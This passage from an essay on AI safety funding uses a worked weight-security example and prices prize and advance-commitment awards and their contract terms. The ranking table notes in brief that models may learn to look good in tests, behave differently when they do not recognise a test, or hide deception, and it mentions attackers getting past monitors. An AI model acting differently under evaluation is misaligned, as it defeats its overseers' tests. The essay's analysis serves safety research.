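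The weight-security measure could have this effect too. A developer that trusts its security may train a model it would otherwise have considered too dangerous to keep on its servers. The funder could ask the developer beforehand which releases or training runs depend on the measure. If the developer says none do, most of the benefit should be lower risk. If the measure is the last condition for a release, the funder is mainly paying for an earlier release and should value the result that way.

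### Which benefits are easiest to measure

These problems affect some kinds of research much more than others. The table ranks six kinds of result by how easy they are to value, starting with the easiest. The order is a judgement, and a well-designed test could move a result up the list.

| Kind of result | What a test can establish | What the funder still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware for security or verification | Whether the device works and how many data centres use it | How determined attackers are, and whether anyone enforces rules that rely on the device |
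| Formal proofs about software | That a program meets its specification | Whether the specification covers the real danger |
| Filters and monitors | How often skilled attackers get past them | How attackers will adapt |
| Training against bad behaviour | How often a model misbehaves in tests | How it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test |
| Interpretability | Whether a method finds faults that researchers planted | Whether it finds natural faults, and whether anyone acts on them |
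| Conceptual work | What other researchers think of it | Nearly everything, including which later results depend on it |

Hardware comes first because an inspector can check whether it works and whether people use it. A formal proof gives more certainty about a narrower claim. For example, a computer can check every step of a proof that a program never sends out unencrypted weights. But the proof doesn't rule out a leak by an employee who has the key, and it holds only if the chip and the rest of the system behave as assumed.

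Filters and monitors rank above training methods because the people attacking them want them to fail, while a model under test may have learned to look good. Interpretability ranks lower because researchers can easily check a method only when they already know the answer, as with Jane Street's backdoor puzzle. Solving such a puzzle doesn't show that the method would find deception that arose on its own in a form nobody expected.

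Conceptual work has no test when it is published. An essay that explains why a popular approach can't work might prevent years of wasted effort, but its value depends on what researchers would otherwise have done. Judges can assess it better a few years later, when they can see which work relied on it, so grants and retroactive prizes suit conceptual work better than a promise to pay for a stated result.

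The ranking isn't a list of priorities. A funder may be able to value a new security device to within a factor of three and an insight into deception only to within a factor of a thousand, but the insight may still be worth more. A funder that used awards for everything would gradually favour results near the top of the table, because those are the ones for which it can specify a target and justify a price.

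## A worked award and the contract terms that go with it

We can now work through the weight-security example from start to finish. Every input, including the cost and success rate of attempts, is invented for illustration, except the US population and the customary $10 million value of a life.

### From a safer server to $272 million

Suppose the yearly chance that somebody steals a frontier model's weights would fall from 5% to 3% if every developer used the security measure. Suppose also that one theft in a thousand leads to a catastrophe that kills 1% of Americans, or 3.4 million people, a loss of $34 trillion.

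| Invented input | Figure | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the yearly chance of theft | 2 percentage points | 2 in 100 |
| Chance that a theft leads to catastrophe | 0.1% | 20 in a million |
| Loss if it does | $34 trillion | $680 million a year |
| Developers who adopt the measure | 40% | $272 million a year |
| Years it stays useful | 2 | $544 million |
| Share of the benefit that would not have come anyway | Half | $272 million |

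The result's social value is $272 million, equivalent to saving 27 American lives on average. If half of the thieves it stopped robbed an unprotected developer instead, the value would fall to $136 million.

### From $272 million to an award of $89 million

Each attempt costs $2 million and has a 5% chance of success. Under the earlier formulas, the 38th attempt adds $2.04 million of expected benefit and the 39th adds only $1.94 million, so the funder wants 38 attempts. These have an 86% chance of producing the measure, and a pot of $89 million just covers the teams' costs on average. The teams spend $76 million and the expected benefit is $233 million, so society's expected net gain is $157 million.

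If the result is worth ten times as much, $2.72 billion, the funder wants 83 attempts and the award rises to $168 million, less than double. If it is worth a tenth as much, $27 million, even the first attempt costs $2 million for an expected benefit of $1.36 million, so the funder should offer no award. An award makes sense only if the result is worth more than $40 million, which is the cost of an attempt divided by its chance of success.

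The next table shows the average net gain to society from each offer, depending on what the result is really worth.

| Offer | Worth $27 million | Worth $272 million | Worth $2.72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| No award | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| $89 million | −$53 million | $157 million | $2.26 billion |
| $168 million | −$139 million | $102 million | $2.52 billion |

When the result is worth $272 million or more, choosing the wrong award of the two costs far less than offering nothing, so the valuation matters mainly for deciding whether to make an offer. But if the result is worth only $27 million, the larger award wastes much more than the smaller one. A funder who seriously doubts that the result is worth more than $40 million has reason to start with the smaller award.

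This conclusion depends on the value being fairly close to the threshold for an award. A result valued at $27 billion would deserve an award even if the estimate were ten times too high.

It also depends on having many independent teams. With only two, the award needed to attract 38 attempts is $146 million, and for 83 attempts it is about $570 million, nearly four times as much. With a single team, the award would be about $270 million for 38 attempts and $2.7 billion for 83, so it would rise in proportion to the value. A funder with a limited budget would settle for fewer attempts, but would still need to know what it was giving up.

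### Changing two inputs at once

Halving any one estimate doesn't change the decision to offer an award, but three mildly optimistic estimates together can justify an award that shouldn't be offered. If adoption is 20% instead of 40%, the value is $136 million and the award is $68 million. If the measure also lasts one year instead of two, the value is $68 million and the award is $51 million. If it also cuts the chance of theft by one percentage point instead of two, the value falls to $34 million and there should be no award.

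The odds of success matter as well. This table varies them together with the value, keeping the cost of an attempt at $2 million.

| Social value | 2% chance per attempt | 5% chance | 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $27 million | No award | No award | $22 million |
| $272 million | $157 million | $89 million | $54 million |
| $2.72 billion | $340 million | $168 million | $95 million |

In the middle row, a fivefold change in the odds changes the award almost threefold. A tenfold increase in value roughly doubles it once the value is well above the dividing line. Before spending more to refine the valuation, the funder might therefore ask a few likely teams what they would try and what it would cost.

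The choice of whose lives to count, and what dollar value to put on each, can affect the award more than all of the above. Suppose the catastrophe would kill 1% of people worldwide, so the measure saves 640 lives on average. At $10 million each, those lives are worth $6.4 billion and justify an award of about $199 million. By one estimate, the pneumococcal scheme saved children's lives for $4,722 each. A charity that could save children through vaccination at that cost would value the 640 lives at $3 million and offer no award.

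### Ranges instead of single figures

A funder who isn't sure of an input can give it several values. Let each of the following have three equally likely figures, independent of the others:

- The measure cuts the yearly chance of theft by 1, 2 or 4 percentage points.
- Adoption is 20%, 40% or 80%.
- The award buys six months, one year or two years of extra protection (usefulness and counterfactual share combined).
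- A theft leads to catastrophe 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of the time.
- The catastrophe kills 0.1%, 1% or 10% of Americans.

That makes 243 combinations. The median value is still $272 million, and 64 of them (26%) are worth less than $40 million. But the average is $5.9 billion, because the high values are much further from the median than the low ones. If the funder has to decide before learning more, and cares about the average outcome, it should use the average, which gives an award of $197 million. Replacing single figures with ranges has multiplied the value by 22 and the award by 2.2.

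About four-fifths of that average comes from the 27 combinations in which 1% of thefts lead to catastrophe and the catastrophe kills 34 million Americans. The funder should ask whether both could be true together, since worse disasters may well be rarer. If the highest death toll always went with the lowest chance of catastrophe, and the lowest toll with the highest chance, the average value would be $432 million and the award $103 million. Under that assumption, only 4% of the combinations fall below $40 million.

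### Which mistakes a contract can correct

A contract can make payment depend on how well the measure resists attack, how many developers use it and how long it lasts, because the funder can check these after making the offer. The funder can't check its estimates of the chance that a theft leads to catastrophe or of the resulting death toll, so no contract term can correct for large errors in them.

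Most protective terms also make the award less attractive. One way to measure that cost is to estimate how far above $89 million the award would have to be to attract the same 38 attempts.

### Paying in stages

The funder could pay part of the award for a weaker measure, but then everyone might aim for the easier target. Suppose a half-strength measure costs $1 million per attempt and succeeds 10% of the time. If it earned half the award, a dollar spent on it would bring twice the expected winnings of a dollar spent on the full measure, before any sharing between winners. To remove that advantage, the funder would have to reduce the lower payment to about $22 million, a quarter of the full award.

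OscarD suggests paying for partial results, and even for promising failures, if teams share what they found. Sharing would save rivals from repeating the work, but it would also give away a team's lead, so a team close to the full award might refuse the smaller payment.

Frontier, the carbon-removal AMC, pays suppliers differently depending on their maturity. Works in Progress reports that young companies typically get $500,000 before they have removed any carbon, while the larger contracts pay an agreed price only for tonnes delivered. By May 2024 Frontier had 29 such young suppliers. At $500,000 each, Frontier would lose about $14.5 million if they all failed, which is under 2% of the $925 million it launched with. RMI, a clean-energy non-profit, says that paying solely on delivery is feasible only for more mature products. Small early payments can support less mature ones, though the funder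 then pays for some failures.

If the funder doubts its cost and odds estimates, it can also start with a small award and raise it if nobody wins. An award of $45 million would attract about five attempts, with a 23% chance of success. Arnesen notes that letting more firms enter only after the first ones fail would lower the commitment but lengthen the wait. Teams that expect a larger award may delay entering or hide a finished result until the increase comes, so the funder should keep the dates and amounts of any increases uncertain.

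### Holding money back until somebody uses the result

A measure can pass every test and still be impractical. Arnesen and Glennerster imagine a cement prize that specifies carbon content, price and strength. The winning cement meets all three requirements but sets too slowly for construction firms to use. Adding a maximum setting time might exclude a much cleaner cement that takes slightly longer to set. They recommend linking payment to what the market does with the product, because no funder can list every requirement in advance. Similarly, a security measure might stop thieves but slow a developer's servers so much that engineers switch it off.

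The funder could pay half the award when the measure passes its attack test and half two years later if developers are using it. Teams that need a 20% annual return and expect a 70% chance of collecting the second half would value the $89 million award at $66 million. That would attract 22 attempts instead of 38, and the chance of success would fall from 86% to 68%. Restoring the 86% chance would require a $119 million award. When a team succeeded, the funder would pay out $101 million on average, about $13 million more than before, but it would keep nearly $60 million if developers weren't using the measure after two years.

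That is probably a good bargain for a measure that requires developers to change how they work, but it is a poor one for a result the funder can use itself.

### Paying for each adopter

The funder can go further and pay in proportion to adoption. At about $2.2 million for each percentage point of developers who adopt the measure, 40% adoption earns the full $89 million and 10% earns $22 million. The payment then depends on actual adoption, one of the inputs the funder was unsure about. If the funder also pays in yearly instalments, the total depends on how long the measure lasts.

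This gives the winning team a reason to make the measure easy to install, but it also brings back the hold-up problem. With ten developers of equal size, each one that signs up is worth $22 million to the team, and a developer who knows this can refuse to sign up without a share. Paying developers separately for installation would weaken that threat but cost the funder more.

Competition between winners causes another loss. Arnesen describes two firms that can each make a product for $2 and compete until the price is $2. If the funder adds a subsidy of $0.75 a unit, they cut the price to $1.25 and earn no more than before. Users gain the whole subsidy, and nobody has a stronger reason to do the research. Under a milder form of competition, in which firms decide how much to produce and the market sets the price, two winners together earn eight-ninths of what one would earn alone. He thinks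 adding 10% to 20% to the commitment would be a crude but fairly accurate allowance.

Software costs almost nothing to copy, so the harsher case may be more accurate for many safety tools. The funder can limit the problem by setting the price developers pay and sending inventors a fixed sum per installation directly. It would also have to forbid refunds, since inventors could otherwise compete by returning part of that sum to developers.

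### Asking users to pay something

Charging users part of the price, as the pneumococcal scheme did with recipient countries, tests demand and also lowers the funder's bill. In Arnesen's livestock example, the commitment would fall from $702 million to $501 million if ranchers were willing to pay $2.25 a dose.

A fee can also drive users away, and the social value lost can be much larger than the money raised. Suppose four of the ten developers would install the security measure for free, but only three would pay $1 million a year for it. Over two years the fee brings in $6 million, but adoption drops from 40% to 30%, which loses $68 million of social value. The funder may get a good enough test by asking developers to supply their own engineers for the installation, because few would do that for something useless.

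Users are also more likely to keep a measure after the subsidy ends if they value it a little. If ranchers stopped vaccinating once payments ended, Arnesen's estimate of the social benefits would fall from $12.5 billion to $4.4 billion. A funder could reserve a last instalment for measures still running a year after the other payments end.

### When the offer ends

An expiry date prevents an old award from paying for something that has since become easy or pointless. But some teams will give up because they might finish too late. If a fifth of the attempts that would have succeeded miss the deadline, the chance of success per attempt drops from 5% to 4%. The right award then rises from $89 million to $102 million, and even with the larger award, the overall chance of success falls from 86% to 82%.

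A shorter payment period can save money in schemes that pay over time. In Arnesen's sensitivity table, the livestock commitment falls from $702 million to $448 million when payments last five years instead of ten, because firms wait less for their income. Yet in the text he describes the effect of duration as minimal.

Contracts differ most on what happens if the need disappears. Kremer and colleagues wanted donors to owe nothing in that case. In 2020, the US government instead guaranteed orders for 900 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine, which it would buy even if others had already dealt with the disease. According to Works in Progress, companies feared that a rival would finish first and the market would vanish. The government accepted the risk of buying vaccine that nobody needed because each firm might otherwise have held back.

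For the security measure, a 25% chance of cancellation would raise the necessary award to $118 million. The funder can reduce the fear of cancellation by listing the exact grounds for it. The Center for Global Development's *Making Markets for Vaccines* (2005) discusses a force majeure clause, which typically voids a contract when unforeseeable events fundamentally change the situation. A loosely worded clause would make it too easy for the funder to cancel in AI, where unforeseen events happen every few months.

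RMI recommends regularly reviewing and updating the definition of what an AMC will buy, so that the AMC doesn't lock in a poor technology. But a team halfway through its work needs the definition to stay the same. A reasonable compromise is to let teams that have already registered choose between the old definition and the new one, at least until a date announced at the start.

### Judges and appeals

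A judge who works for the funder has a reason to find fault with the winner, because a rejection saves $89 million. If entrants feared a 20% chance of wrongful rejection, the necessary award would rise to $111 million. An independent panel with a right of appeal might reduce the feared chance to 5% and the award to $93 million. The difference would pay for many days of experts' time. The Center for Global Development's proposal included an Independent Adjudication Committee and described its cost as modest.

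OscarD sees another use for independent judges in AI safety, where some people are wary of money from employees of AI companies. Having outsiders apply clear criteria would reduce that worry but not end it, because the judges must know enough to assess the work, and many people who do have worked for those companies or hope to.

Only losing teams appeal, so a panel that makes random mistakes will reverse some correct rejections but never an incorrect award. For a measurable target, it is safer to let the panel order a new attack test than to let it overturn the result by argument. The losing team could pay for the test and get a refund if it passes.

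### Making the promise believable

The funder can also hold up a winning team by paying less than it promised once the measure exists. The Center for Global Development calls this time inconsistency, meaning that the best policy changes over time in a way people can predict from the outset. The usual remedy is an arrangement that stops the funder from reconsidering.

Doubt about payment makes a prize more expensive to fund. If teams put the chance of non-payment at 30%, the award has to be $127 million to have the same effect as a guaranteed $89 million. The Future Fund's collapse with FTX shows that a funder can fail to pay without acting in bad faith. OscarD advises setting up prizes through a reputable body with a very low risk of bankruptcy.

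The most direct solution is to put the money in escrow, where a third party holds it and pays the winner. But the funder gives up some investment returns. If it could earn 10% a year elsewhere and the escrow account earns 4%, locking up $89 million for three years costs about $18 million. On these figures, escrow is cheaper than a larger unsecured award if teams put the risk of non-payment above roughly 20%.

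Frontier does not use escrow. Its members agree on a total and a yearly spending schedule, then sign identical contracts directly with each supplier. The contracts are legally binding, and a supplier can show one to a bank as evidence that it has a buyer. The arrangement takes work. Frontier had about sixteen employees in 2024, and Works in Progress mentions that the contracts for Gavi's vaccines ran to thousands of pages.

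Unlike those carbon-removal contracts, which name a supplier, an open award is a promise to whoever succeeds. The funder could sign a short contract with each registered team so that the team can enforce the promise in court. A new funder might also start with a smaller award for an easier target and pay it promptly, because a record of paying would reduce the premium teams demand on the next award.
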